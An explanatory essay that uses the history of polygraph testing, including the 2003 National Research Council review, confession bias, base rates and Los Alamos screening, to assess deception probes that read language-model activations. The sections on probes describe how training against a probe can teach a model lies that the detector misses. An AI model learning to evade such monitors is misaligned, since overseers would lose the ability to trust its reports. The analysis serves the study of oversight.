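# What the history of polygraph testing predicts about training AI against lie detectors

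## How polygraph tests and AI deception probes work

A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance during questioning, and an examiner infers from the record whether the person lied. A deception probe is a small statistical classifier for language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. It takes a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text, and outputs a score for deception. Polygraphs have been used for a century, often on people with a reason to beat the test, while deception probes are only a few years old. Researchers have already begun to train models on feedback that a probe helps to produce. How far the history of polygraphs applies to probes depends on what the two instruments have in common.

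Several people can be credited with inventing the polygraph. William Moulton Marston, a graduate student at Harvard, began trying to detect deception from systolic blood pressure in 1915. In 1921 John Larson, a police officer in Berkeley, California, with a doctorate in physiology, built a machine that recorded several signals continuously and simultaneously. Leonarde Keeler patented a later version and, according to the historical notes in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), controlled who could buy it and marketed it to business and government. Larson published his work openly and grew uneasy about its official use. He eventually called the device his "Frankenstein's monster", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Creator of One of the First ‘Lie Detectors’ …* (2024).

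### From charts to a verdict

Polygraph examiners infer deception from physical responses and do not claim to measure it directly. The National Research Council sets out the chain of inference: a lie about something important produces a psychological state such as fear of detection, that state causes a physical response, the sensors record it, and the scoring picks out the part that lying caused. People differ so much in how strongly they react that the absolute size of a response is useless as evidence. Examiners therefore compare a person's responses to questions about the matter under investigation with their responses to other questions, and the test formats differ mainly in what those other questions are.

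A polygraph examination begins with a pretest interview, which can last from 30 minutes to two hours or longer. The examiner goes over the questions and may try to convince the examinee that the instrument will expose any lie. In one demonstration, the examinee picks a playing card and denies having picked each card in turn, and the examiner then identifies the lie. The National Research Council notes that some of these demonstrations involve deceiving the examinee. Persuasion matters in theory because a liar who doubts the machine has less to fear from it. For the recorded part, Heo and Hwang (2025), in *Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm*, describe a five-minute test of 10 to 12 yes-or-no questions. Examiners repeat the questions to obtain several charts.

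The comparison question test is the commonest format worldwide. Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka (2019), in *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field*, give a sample set for a robbery:

- Relevant question: "Did you rob the Mart last night?"
- Comparison question: "Did you ever take something that did not belong to you?"
- Neutral question: "Did you live in the United States?"

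The comparison question is deliberately broad. Almost everyone has taken something that wasn't theirs, and in the probable-lie version the examiner steers the examinee towards denying it, so even an honest person probably lies. In the directed-lie version the examiner tells the examinee to answer falsely. The theory predicts that an innocent examinee will worry more about the comparison question than about the robbery, and that the robber will do the reverse. An older format compared the relevant questions only with neutral ones. But truthful people also react more strongly to accusations than to neutral questions, which is the reason Heo and Hwang give for comparing the relevant and comparison questions.

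To score a chart, the examiner compares the response to each relevant question with the response to a nearby comparison question, channel by channel, and gives each comparison a number from +3 to −3. A positive number means that the comparison question drew the stronger reaction, which counts towards truthfulness, and a negative number means that the relevant question did. The examiner then adds up the numbers, which would total 27 scores for three relevant questions, three channels and three charts. A sum above one cut-off is judged truthful, a sum below another is judged deceptive, and anything in between is inconclusive. The National Research Council calls the cut-offs policy choices, and nothing in physiology determines them. It also worried that examiners could shift results without changing the cut-offs, because the atmosphere they create in the examination can affect how strongly the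 examinee reacts.

The concealed information test checks whether the examinee recognises a detail that only someone involved in the crime would know. After a burglary, the examiner might ask whether the intruder came in by the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony or a room on the second floor. The examinee, who claims not to know, hears each option in turn. All five are alike to an innocent person, so general nervousness should not produce a stronger reaction to any one of them. If an innocent person's strongest reaction falls at random, it has a one in five chance of landing on the true option, and a one in 625 chance of doing so on all of four separate questions. The usual explanation of a guilty person's reaction is the orienting response, an automatic reaction to stimuli that are new or personally significant. *Neural Signals Associated with Orienting Response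 and Arousal Inhibition in Concealed Information Test* (2024) also discusses a newer proposal, that the effort to suppress arousal contributes to the reaction.

Matsuda and colleagues insist that this is a test of memory and does not aim to detect deception. Its logic is tighter than the comparison question test's, because the examiner does not have to guess which of two questions would worry an innocent person more. But it needs details that have stayed secret, and an innocent person can learn them from rumour or an earlier interrogation. Coincidence can also mislead the examiner. For example, someone who has just bought a watch may react to the word "watch" in a list of stolen goods. Japanese examiners ask about such associations beforehand and often replace the item. Japan is the only country that uses the format widely in criminal investigations, with about 100 examiners handling some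 5,000 cases a year.

### From activations to a score

Software can score polygraph charts. According to the National Research Council, the developers of PolyScore, a program from Johns Hopkins University, largely used logistic regression. The program computes a weighted sum of features of the recorded signals and converts it into a probability of deception. A standard deception probe does the same calculation with a model's activations instead of bodily measurements.

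Building a deception probe starts with labelled examples. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) assembled about 65,000 pairs of answers, one truthful and one deceptive, to the same query. In one example, an AI assistant has a log showing that an app recommended unsuitable content to under-age users, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident, while the deceptive one denies it. A response counted as deceptive only if the preceding context directly contradicted it, which makes the labels more reliable. Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the examples to train the probe.

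The researcher then runs each response through the model and records the activations. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. The list from one chosen layer is the vector h. Cundy and Gleave took it from the middle layer, at the last token of the response. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, scored an average over the whole response, and compared layers one-fifth and two-thirds of the way through the model. The better layer depended on the kind of lie.

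The probe itself is one line:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its weight. The constant b shifts the sum up or down. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives about 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives about 0.12. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b until p is high for deceptive examples and low for honest ones.

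The last step is to choose a threshold above which a response counts as deceptive. Moustafa and colleagues used 0.5 by default. Cundy and Gleave adjusted the threshold to produce the error rate they wanted to study, so here too the threshold is a choice about which mistakes to tolerate.

A probe with many weights and few training examples can separate its training data perfectly and still fail on new data. The National Research Council found the same problem in polygraph scoring. Its analysis of several hundred examinations from criminal cases suggested that, with enough features, it was easy to build an algorithm that looked perfect. Such algorithms often do much worse on cases not used to fit them.

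Researchers who build probes have some advantages over polygraph examiners. They can collect thousands of labelled lies from the model they are studying, which an examiner cannot do with a suspect before the test, and their method works even if the model does not fear detection. Most probes do not ask the model a question. One exception is the follow-up probe, which appends "Was your last response deceptive?" with the answer "No" already filled in, then reads the model's activations at that point.

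The examples can be on-policy, meaning that the model under study wrote them, or off-policy, meaning that they came from elsewhere. The pairs that Cundy and Gleave used were off-policy, since other companies' models wrote them and the probe worked on the activations of a Llama model processing them. A person who reads a stranger's lie aloud may not react like a person who is lying, and a model's activations may also differ between processing another model's lie and telling its own. The same terms describe training methods. Off-policy training teaches a model from a fixed set of responses, while in on-policy training the model writes its own responses and receives rewards for them, so it can find answers outside any fixed set, including lies that a detector misses.

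### Error rates and base rates

At any given threshold, a detector's true positive rate is the share of deceptive cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest cases it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector scores a random deceptive case above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Polygraph reviews call it the accuracy index.

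Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.8. On the curve that the National Research Council draws for such a test, a "friendly" threshold catches 50% of deceptive cases and flags 12% of honest ones, while a "suspicious" threshold catches 88% and flags 50%. The value of a flag also depends on the base rate, the share of all tested cases that are in fact deceptive. With the friendly threshold and 1,000 responses, the results would be:

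| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses flagged | 250 of 500 | 5 of 10 |
| Honest responses flagged | 60 of 500 | about 119 of 990 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 81% | 4% |

The two columns differ only in the population tested, but a flag from the same detector is strong evidence in one population and nearly useless by itself in the other.

### Incidents, screening and the uses of an AI detector

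A specific-incident polygraph test concerns one known event, such as a theft, and there is often independent reason to suspect the examinee. Questions like "Did you take the file home yesterday?" have a clear true answer. Screening tests many people, such as employees, for wrongdoing when nobody knows of a particular event, so the questions have to be generic, such as "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" An employee who once talked carelessly at home may not know whether "no" would be a lie. The National Research Council points out that examinees can believe they are lying when their answers are factually true, or believe they are telling the truth when their answers are false. The concealed information test can't be used for screening, because without a known event there are no secret details to ask about.

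AI detectors can be used for both specific-incident tests and screening. Auditing examines a model for hidden traits or goals. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to hold a belief about the user's gender and deny having it, then asked about it directly, along with control questions about things like the user's age or hair colour. This is close to a specific-incident test if the auditor knows what to ask. Monitoring is a form of screening that scores a model's ordinary outputs while it works and flags suspicious ones. The base rate of deception is usually low if the model is mostly honest.

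A detector can also shape a model's training. In SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), the method that Cundy and Gleave studied, a probe selects which responses an expensive, reliable reviewer checks, and the reviewer's judgements are used to train the model. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) covers a cheaper variant that rejects every flagged response without review. In both methods, the detector's results change the model being tested. Auditing and monitoring need not change the model, although a developer who keeps the models that pass an audit and discards the rest applies a mild form of the same pressure.

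### A correlate of lying

In 1917 Marston offered his blood-pressure test to a wartime committee of the National Research Council. John Shepard, who evaluated the proposal, thought other bodily reactions might be more sensitive indicators, but objected that "the same results would be caused by so many different circumstances" that judging an individual case would be practically impossible. His objection still applies to the polygraph, because fear, anger, excitement and anxiety about the test can all produce the responses it records, whether or not the person is lying.

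Like polygraphs, probes can respond to things that correlate with lying rather than to lying itself. Cooney and colleagues define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false, so a model that sincerely believes the sky is green does not lie when it says so. They note that a detector might respond to general misbehaviour and still look like a lie detector in tests. Moustafa and colleagues describe earlier work in which linear probes failed when statements changed from affirmative to negated form, and Cundy and Gleave found that their own detector relied somewhat on the syntax of a response. *Caught in the Act* (2025) reports two checks that can help find such shortcuts. One repeatedly removes the direction a probe has found in order to count how many directions carry the signal. The other traces which information drives the score. These checks help identify the correlate,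 but they cannot guarantee that it will stay tied to lying once someone has a reason to change it.

Cundy and Gleave quote Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The measure was informative because it usually correlated with what it was meant to measure, and optimizing for it can break that correlation.

An examinee can try to pass a polygraph by altering their bodily responses while still lying. Polygraph researchers call any deliberate attempt to change the result a countermeasure. A model can learn to evade a probe during training without anyone, including the model, intending it. Training strengthens whatever behaviour the feedback rewards, so if the feedback favours lies that the probe misses, those lies can become more common. Training can also make the model honest if the probe catches enough lies that telling the truth earns more reward.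 Cundy and Gleave obtained both outcomes with SOLiD under different training conditions.

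## The 2003 review of polygraph accuracy

Supporters and critics of the polygraph still argue over a 2003 review by a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The committee focused on the use of polygraphs to screen employees, but nearly all the studies it assessed were of tests about specific incidents, so its accuracy estimates do not apply to screening.

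The National Research Council's committee found 194 separate studies and set six minimum requirements. Among other things, a study had to establish the truth independently of the test, include both guilty and innocent people, and have someone score the charts without knowing who was guilty. Only 57 studies met the requirements and reported usable figures, and the committee considered most of those weak. Its members rated them from 1 (best) to 5 for the soundness of their design and for their relevance to real polygraph use. Just 18% averaged 2 or better for design, and 9% did so for relevance. The studies differed too much to pool into a single estimate, so the committee concentrated on the middle half of the results.

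### Accuracy in the laboratory and the field

Fifty of the 57 studies that the National Research Council reviewed took place in laboratories. In a typical experiment, some volunteers commit a mock crime, others only witness it or know nothing about it, and researchers test whether a polygraph can tell the groups apart. The participants were mostly students, military trainees and other volunteers, and few had any experience of polygraphs. The median dataset covered 48 people. Researchers still use this design. In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, for example, an experienced examiner gave every volunteer a concealed information test about a mock theft.

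The other seven studies used charts from the case files of police forces and polygraph examiners. Researchers compared the test results with what later emerged about each case, usually through a confession or apparently conclusive evidence.

| | Laboratory | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 52 | 7 |
| Examinations | 3,099 | 582 |
| Median AUROC | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Spread of AUROC | 0.81 to 0.91 (middle half) | 0.71 to 0.999 (all seven) |

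The committee considered the two medians statistically indistinguishable because there were so few field studies. The share of correct verdicts also depends on the cut-off and the base rate, so an AUROC of 0.86 does not mean that 86% of verdicts are correct.

The results varied widely between studies. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged about 10% of truthful people, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% in one study to 100% in another. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 30%, the share ranged from about 64% to 100%. Chance explains some of this variation, since most studies were small, but the margins of error of many studies did not overlap.

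The committee found little that explained why accuracy varied between studies. Concealed information tests had a slightly higher median AUROC than comparison question tests (0.88 against 0.85), but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy was also unrelated to a study's size, the committee's ratings of its quality, or who paid for it. An agency that wanted to use the polygraph therefore couldn't tell from the research whether its own results would fall near the top or bottom of the range.

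### Why the committee thought the figures were too high

The National Research Council found that theory gave no clear guidance about whether higher stakes would make polygraph tests more or less accurate. A volunteer who fails a test about a mock theft loses very little, while a real suspect could go to prison. Polygraph examiners often argue that laboratory studies therefore underestimate accuracy, since a liar with more to lose should react more strongly. But an innocent person also has more to lose, and fear of a false accusation could produce the same reactions as lying. Only one of the laboratory studies had stakes that mattered to the participants outside the laboratory, and it was too small to settle the question.

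Other differences between the laboratory and the field more clearly suggest that laboratory studies overestimate accuracy in the field. Laboratory examiners are usually better trained than those in the field, and their equipment is better maintained. They also test people during or just after the event, before memories fade. Everyone in the experiment has done the same clear-cut thing, whereas real cases vary and are often ambiguous.

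The committee supported this argument with evidence from medicine. Researchers have often compared medical tests' early results with their later performance, and the tests seldom do as well in general use as in their first evaluations. The first evaluations tend to use patients who clearly have the disease and have no other conditions that might confuse the result, and expert technicians handle the samples. In general use, doctors test people with earlier or milder cases, other illnesses or interfering medication, and technicians handle the samples less carefully. This analogy gives a good reason to expect polygraphs to be less accurate in general use, but doesn't indicate how much less.

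Field studies avoid the problem of artificial crimes but have their own biases. An examiner normally knows something about the case before the test, and any suspicion can affect the session and the examinee's reactions. Having a second examiner score the charts without background information does not solve this, because the first examiner's expectations may already have affected the recorded responses.

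### Confessions as proof of guilt

A field study can only measure accuracy if the researchers know who was lying. They often rely on confessions, but a suspect who fails a polygraph is more likely to be interrogated and confess. The test result therefore influences whether a case enters the study.

The National Research Council works through an example. Suppose that 300 guilty suspects take a polygraph, and 200 of them fail. The true positive rate is therefore 67%. Suppose also that 30% of those who fail go on to confess, but only 10% of those who pass. If nothing else ever settles the remaining cases, a researcher who relies on confessions will see only the bottom row of this table:

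| | Failed the test | Passed the test | Share who failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All guilty suspects | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Guilty suspects who confessed | 60 | 10 | 86% |

The researcher would report that the polygraph catches 86% of liars. Most of the errors would be missing from the data, because guilty suspects who passed the test usually had no reason to confess. This would happen without anyone misreading a chart or inventing a result.

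The calculation works for any test. If s is the true positive rate, and a suspect who fails is k times as likely to confess as one who passes, the rate that the researcher sees is:

apparent rate = ks / (ks + 1 − s)

In the example, s is 0.67 and k is 3. If s rises to 0.8 and k stays at 3, the apparent rate is 92%. But a bad test can also have a high apparent rate. A test that flagged guilty people by tossing a coin would have an apparent rate of 75% if failing made a confession three times as likely, and 95% if it made one 20 times as likely. If the police only interrogated people who failed, every confirmed liar would have failed the test, and the apparent rate would be 100% however bad the test was.

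The committee notes that a similar bias can affect the results for innocent people. An innocent suspect is often cleared by someone else's confession. But if the suspect fails the polygraph, investigators may concentrate on that person and never find the culprit. Then no one else confesses, and the false positive stays out of the sample too.

A polygraph examiner could be wrong many times without finding out. Skeptical Inquirer (2005) describes an examiner who told the Minnesota legislature in 1975 that nobody had ever proved him wrong, although he had tested people over 20,000 times. The magazine points out that examiners tend to use the polygraph when other evidence is weak, and that investigators seldom look further if they treat the result as definitive.

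The 30% and 10% in the example are hypothetical, and the size of the bias in real studies is unknown. The field studies generally did not report whether a confession came during the examination or as a consequence of it. The committee excluded studies with no independent evidence of the truth, but this did not remove the bias, since a confession can be true and still depend on the test result.

A field experiment could avoid the problem. For instance, an agency could test people, file the results without acting on them, and later establish the truth by other means. The committee also suggested placing trained actors among real job applicants, or showing some examiners a chart recorded from a different person. If examiners did equally well with the wrong chart, their success could not have come from the polygraph recording. The committee found no field experiments in the literature on polygraph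 accuracy. Such experiments would be expensive and difficult to run, and agencies that already trust the polygraph may consider it unethical to withhold its results. Medical researchers have largely overcome similar obstacles.

### No tested theory and little progress

Laboratory results show how a polygraph performs on people like the participants in situations like the experiment. Researchers can't easily recruit spies or terrorists for experiments. To judge whether the results apply to such people, researchers would need a well-supported explanation of why lying produces the physiological responses a polygraph records and what else can produce them. The National Research Council found several theories, but nobody had investigated any of them in detail in the context of polygraph testing.

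According to one of them, conflict theory, lying creates a conflict between the habit of answering honestly and the wish to deny the truth, which produces a large physical reaction. The theory does not easily explain why people also react to questions when they give no spoken answer. An innocent person who expects a false accusation could also experience a conflict with the examiner and react strongly to the relevant questions. In another theory, the reaction is a conditioned response, in which a question about the crime brings back some of the emotion that the guilty person felt at the time or has learned to associate with lying.

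These theories have practical consequences. If fear of an accusation is enough to cause a reaction, the test will be less accurate for innocent people who have reason to expect one. The National Research Council reported some evidence that truthful people from stigmatised groups, and truthful people whom others believe to be guilty, may react in the way examiners expect of liars. Nobody knew how much such factors affected results in the field. Researchers also can't try every possible countermeasure, but a tested theory would help them predict which ones might work.

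Accuracy had not improved over time either. If anything, the committee found a slight downward trend when it compared the results with the dates of the studies. A review for Congress had already found large differences in accuracy between studies in 1983. Its chapter *Factors Affecting Polygraph Examination Validity* examined possible explanations, such as the examiner's training and the examinee's personality, and found that the evidence on many of them was contradictory or missing. Experience appeared to help in one study, where experienced examiners judged 91% of charts correctly, compared with 78% for trainees. In 2003, the National Research Council concluded that polygraph research had not accumulated knowledge the way a scientific field normally does. It expected only modest gains from further work on the technique because the responses it measures are ambiguous.

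The National Research Council committee also questioned how complete the published research was. US agencies that relied on the polygraph had paid for most of it, and the Department of Defense's polygraph institute both sponsored research and trained examiners. The committee heard allegations that agencies had suppressed unwelcome findings, but it did not investigate them. It roughly compared studies by funding source and found no systematic difference in their results. That is mildly reassuring, but a comparison of published studies can't detect the effect of unpublished ones.

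The National Research Council's committee concluded that specific-incident tests can distinguish lies from the truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". This conclusion applied only to people like those in the studies, who had no training in countermeasures. The committee was confident that the published accuracy figures were too high for ordinary practice, but said it lacked the evidence to estimate by how much. It thought accuracy in screening was almost certainly lower still.

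### The dispute since 2003

The polygraph profession had long claimed much higher accuracy. Ansley (1990), in the journal *Polygraph*, listed field studies in which examiners were right about 96% to 100% of the time. *The Validity and Reliability of Polygraph Testing* (1997), a compendium in the same journal, gave an average accuracy of 98% for 12 studies covering 2,174 field examinations.

Ansley's table shows how such figures can arise. It counts the decisions of the original examiners, who would normally have known something about the case, and leaves out inconclusive results. One entry is a 1987 study by Christopher Patrick and William Iacono, in which examiners were right in 78 of 81 cases. All three errors were among the 30 truthful examinees, an error rate of 10%, and there were none among the 51 deceptive ones.

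Iacono (2001), in *Forensic "Lie Detection"*, argued that the comparison question test is biased against innocent people and that the research was too flawed to give a satisfactory estimate of its error rate. After the National Research Council's 2003 review, supporters claimed that the test was at least 90% accurate and that the review agreed with them. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, replied that supporters had misrepresented the review. They accepted that the test does better than chance, but maintained that its error rate is unknown and that the quality of research had changed little in 15 years.

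Supporters' main reply is a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) combined 138 datasets containing 11,053 decisions. More than 40% of the datasets appeared after the 2003 review had stopped collecting studies. The authors have a professional interest in the subject. Charles Honts has done research on the comparison question test since 1980, and Mark Handler works for Converus, a lie-detection company. They included studies that earlier reviewers had rejected as substandard, to avoid accusations of picking favourable ones.

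Honts and colleagues mainly measure accuracy by the correlation between the truth and the test result, with an inconclusive result counted as halfway between the two verdicts. A perfect test would score 1 and a useless one 0. The average was 0.69, which they convert to an AUROC of 0.91. This is at the top of the middle range that the National Research Council reported in 2003. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether the studies' figures apply to real investigations than about the figures themselves.

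The results do not support a general claim of 90% accuracy either. For the 11 studies closest to the median, Honts and colleagues report that 86% of decisions were correct, excluding inconclusive results. Since 10% of guilty and 18% of innocent people received an inconclusive result, the examiners reached a correct verdict in between 70% and 77% of all tests. That is still far better than unaided judgement, which is right about 54% of the time. The studies also still disagreed with each other. Almost all of the variation between them reflected real differences rather than chance, and the factors Honts and colleagues examined left most of it unexplained.

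The most disputed finding is that field studies had better results than experiments, with averages of 0.76 and 0.64. Honts and colleagues also found that the test did better when more depended on the result:

| What depended on the result | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.61 |
| A reward of some kind | 0.65 |
| Real-world consequences | 0.76 |

They conclude that experiments are a reasonable guide to the field and, if anything, underestimate accuracy there. But nearly all the studies with real-world consequences were field studies, which also use confessions to establish guilt. The higher accuracy in field studies could come from stronger motivation, from the errors that confession-based studies miss, or from both. Experiments are a better test of motivation because they don't rely on confessions. In them, the difference between offering a reward and offering none was small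 and not statistically significant. This weakens the argument that higher stakes explain the better field results, although a laboratory reward is a poor substitute for the threat of prison.

In the same table, the polygraph distinguished liars from truthful people fairly well even when nothing was at stake. This is hard to explain if the test depends on fear of punishment, as a popular theory holds.

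Honts and colleagues concede that almost all field studies establish guilt from confessions, and they call the lack of variety in methods disturbing. They point to two exceptions, published in 2013 and 2014, which estimated accuracy without confessions, using paired tests and an algorithm. These studies had correlations of 0.80 and 0.72, compared with a simple average of 0.71 for all the field studies. If confessions greatly inflated the other results, we would expect these two studies to have lower correlations. This is the supporters' best evidence, but it comes from two of 50 studies, and critics also dispute the method.

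The critics rely partly on a thought experiment, much like the coin toss described above, in which a test no better than chance appears highly accurate. Honts and colleagues object that this is speculation, not evidence. They are right that it can't show how accurate the polygraph is, and the laboratory studies are good evidence that it does better than a coin toss. But the thought experiment does show that a high score in a confession-based study is compatible with a wide range of true accuracy. The critics also suspect that weaker journals inflate the published figures. The meta-analysis gives little support for this, since peer-reviewed studies averaged higher than the others (0.71 against 0.64).

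Wrongful convictions provide evidence about polygraph accuracy that does not depend on the examinee confessing. Honts and colleagues cite a 2013 survey of people who took polygraph tests before they were wrongly convicted. About 63% of the tests supported the defendant's innocence. This sample is also biased, possibly in the opposite direction. Innocent suspects who pass a polygraph may be less likely to face trial, so those who fail could be overrepresented among the wrongly convicted.

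There is more agreement about everyday practice. Honts and colleagues believe the method can be accurate but say weak professional standards reduce its accuracy in the field. Only 26 US states license examiners, and many working examiners did not attend an accredited school. An agency's choice of cut-offs can matter even more. An FBI agent testified in court that the FBI put heavy emphasis on not missing liars and treated inconclusive results as signs of deception. Honts calculated that only 17% of innocent people would avoid interrogation under this policy.

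Attempts to improve the polygraph with machine learning face the same problem of establishing the truth. In *Building a second-opinion tool for classical polygraph*, Asonov, Krylov and colleagues (2023) describe software they trained at Sberbank, a Russian bank, to find mistakes in examiners' conclusions. The training data came from 2,094 screening tests, labelled with the examiners' own verdicts. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2024) objected in *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research* that nobody knew which of those verdicts were correct. The developers answered that they had found 30 problematic conclusions and corrected them before training the final model. But as Kotsoglou and Biedermann point out, a reviewer of the same chart can only agree or disagree with the first examiner, and a disagreement doesn't establish which of them is wrong. Software trained this way may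 be more consistent than human examiners, but its agreement with them can't show how often it detects a lie.

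## Screening nuclear laboratory staff for spies

The US Department of Energy commissioned the 2003 review of polygraph research during a dispute with its own scientists. The department oversees three nuclear weapons laboratories, including Los Alamos, and had begun to polygraph employees there to look for spies. Many of the scientists doubted that the test worked.

### From an espionage alarm to a testing programme

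*Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007) reports that before 1999 the department had used polygraphs only to investigate specific events. Government reviewers had criticised its security for years, and in 1998 intelligence suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the laboratories. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a physicist at Los Alamos. President Clinton ordered the department to strengthen its counterintelligence work and to consider polygraph screening. A 1988 law generally stopped private employers from screening staff with polygraphs, but it exempted government agencies and let them test contractors who worked on nuclear weapons.

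Screening began in March 1999 with about 800 employees in high-risk programmes, by Cumming's count, though the National Research Council puts the original requirement at about 1,300. Examiners asked about espionage, sabotage, terrorism, leaks of classified information, unauthorised foreign contacts and deliberate damage to government information or defence systems. In August the Department of Energy proposed testing 3,000 people. That autumn Congress made the programme compulsory and extended it to 13,000. In December, after protests from laboratory staff, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson announced that testing 800 would be enough. The first formal screening rule, the department's *Polygraph Examination Regulation* (1999), appeared the same month. Congress nevertheless expanded the programme again in 2000. Employees could decline the test, but the department could then refuse them the position,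 according to an appendix to the 2003 review from the National Academies Press.

According to Cumming, the department gave three reasons for screening: to deter leaks and give early warning of them, to speed up interim security clearances, and to let employees under suspicion resolve the matter quickly. The last two reasons only make sense if passing the test is good evidence of innocence.

A panel of experts that reported to the House intelligence committee in 2000 called the polygraph an essential part of counterintelligence. It also found that many laboratory employees had a "very negative" attitude to the test. The panel attributed this to scientists' preference for precise and reliable techniques, and conceded that the polygraph was not one. In 2001 Congress told the department to design a new programme that took account of the review, which was still under way.

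### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

To illustrate the department's problem, the National Research Council imagined a workforce of 10,000 people that included 10 spies. It assumed a test with an AUROC of 0.90, which it thought was better than polygraphs achieve in practice. The results depend on whether the test uses a "suspicious" threshold, which flags people readily, or a "friendly" one, which flags fewer.

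| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies flagged | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees flagged | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

The suspicious threshold flags 1,606 people, 8 of whom are spies, so a flagged person has about a 0.5% chance of being a spy. With the friendly threshold, 2 of the 41 people flagged are spies. That raises the chance to about 5%, but the other 8 spies keep their jobs and their access to secrets. The friendly threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, which is still less than the roughly 99.9% that a test would get right by passing everyone.

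The same calculation works for any base rate. If r is the base rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then:

chance that a flagged person is a spy = rt / (rt + (1 − r)f)

A flag multiplies the odds that an employee is a spy by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. At the suspicious threshold, these rates are 80% and 16%, so a flag multiplies the odds by 5. At the friendly threshold, they are 20% and about 0.4%, so a flag multiplies the odds by about 51. The odds before the test are 1 to 999, so a flag raises them to about 1 to 200 at the suspicious threshold and about 1 to 20 at the friendly one. In both cases the flag is evidence against the employee, but the employee is still very probably innocent.

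The table below keeps the two thresholds fixed and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Chance that a flagged person is guilty (suspicious) | Chance that a flagged person is guilty (friendly) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 34% |
| 1 in 10 | 36% | 85% |
| 1 in 2 | 83% | 98% |

The bottom row could describe criminal suspects. A detective could use the polygraph for years, find that most people who fail are guilty, and reasonably conclude that it works, even though most of the people who failed it at Los Alamos would be innocent.

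A more accurate polygraph would still flag many innocent people for each spy it caught, because spies are so rare. The National Research Council calculates this ratio as (f/t) × (1 − r)/r, where f is the fraction of innocent people flagged, t is the fraction of guilty people caught, and r is the base rate of guilt. National Academies Press' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, another appendix to the review, gives the results for a threshold that catches half of the guilty. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a test with an AUROC of 0.60 flags 545 innocent people for each spy it catches. Raising the AUROC to 0.80 reduces this to 232, and raising it to 0.90 reduces it to 70, about an eighth of the original number. The base rate has a much larger effect. For the same test, the ratio is 999 times higher when 1 in 1,000 people are guilty than when half are.

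These figures come from a simple statistical model, and the National Research Council warned against taking them literally, though it expected other plausible models to give results of the same order of magnitude. Nobody knows the true base rate of spies, because some are never caught. But the council could point to only one major spy caught in the FBI, out of perhaps 100,000 agents in the bureau's history. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one in 2,000 people flagged at the suspicious threshold would be a spy.

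Lesser offences, such as telling a spouse about classified work, are much more common than spying, so a screening programme can uncover many of them and still be almost useless for finding spies.

### Why screening is less accurate

The calculation above assumes a higher AUROC than the polygraph probably achieves in screening. However, the American Polygraph Association, the largest association of examiners in the United States, saw no reason to expect screening to be substantially less accurate than specific-incident testing. Cumming reports its argument that both use the same physiological measures and may rely on the same psychological principles. The association blamed the shortage of direct evidence on limited research funding.

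The comparison question test relies on the contrast between a specific relevant question and a broad comparison question, but in screening both are broad. "Have you had any unauthorised foreign contacts?" is much closer to "Have you ever broken a rule at work?" than a question about a particular robbery would be. The National Research Council therefore thought it plausible that the reactions of liars and truthful people would be harder to tell apart in screening.

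Employees' uncertainty about what counts as a lie adds to the problem. Two people who have made the same small mistake, such as going to the bathroom without turning on a classified computer's secure screen saver, may disagree about whether the question covers it, and their bodies may react differently when asked. An examiner can explain what the question covers, but can't remove all the doubt unless the employee mentions what is causing it.

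A polygraph result is harder to check in screening than in a theft investigation, where the missing property may turn up or someone else may confess. After a screening test, there is often nothing to discover that would show whether an employee's "no" was true. The National Research Council found no clear and stable agreement, in any federal agency that screened staff, about what counted as a correct result. Agencies sometimes judged the polygraph by its ability to detect major violations and sometimes by the number of admissions it produced, however minor. They also did not keep records in a form that would let anyone calculate its accuracy.

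The committee found only one study of real screening, which covered 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport between 1995 and 1997. The AUROC was 0.81, well above chance but in the bottom quarter of the results the committee had collected. The applicants answered questions about convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use. Those questions are more definite than most in an espionage test, and researchers can look up convictions and bankruptcies. The study also relied on examiners' impressions of the charts and failed the committee's minimum standards, so it is weak evidence about nuclear laboratories.

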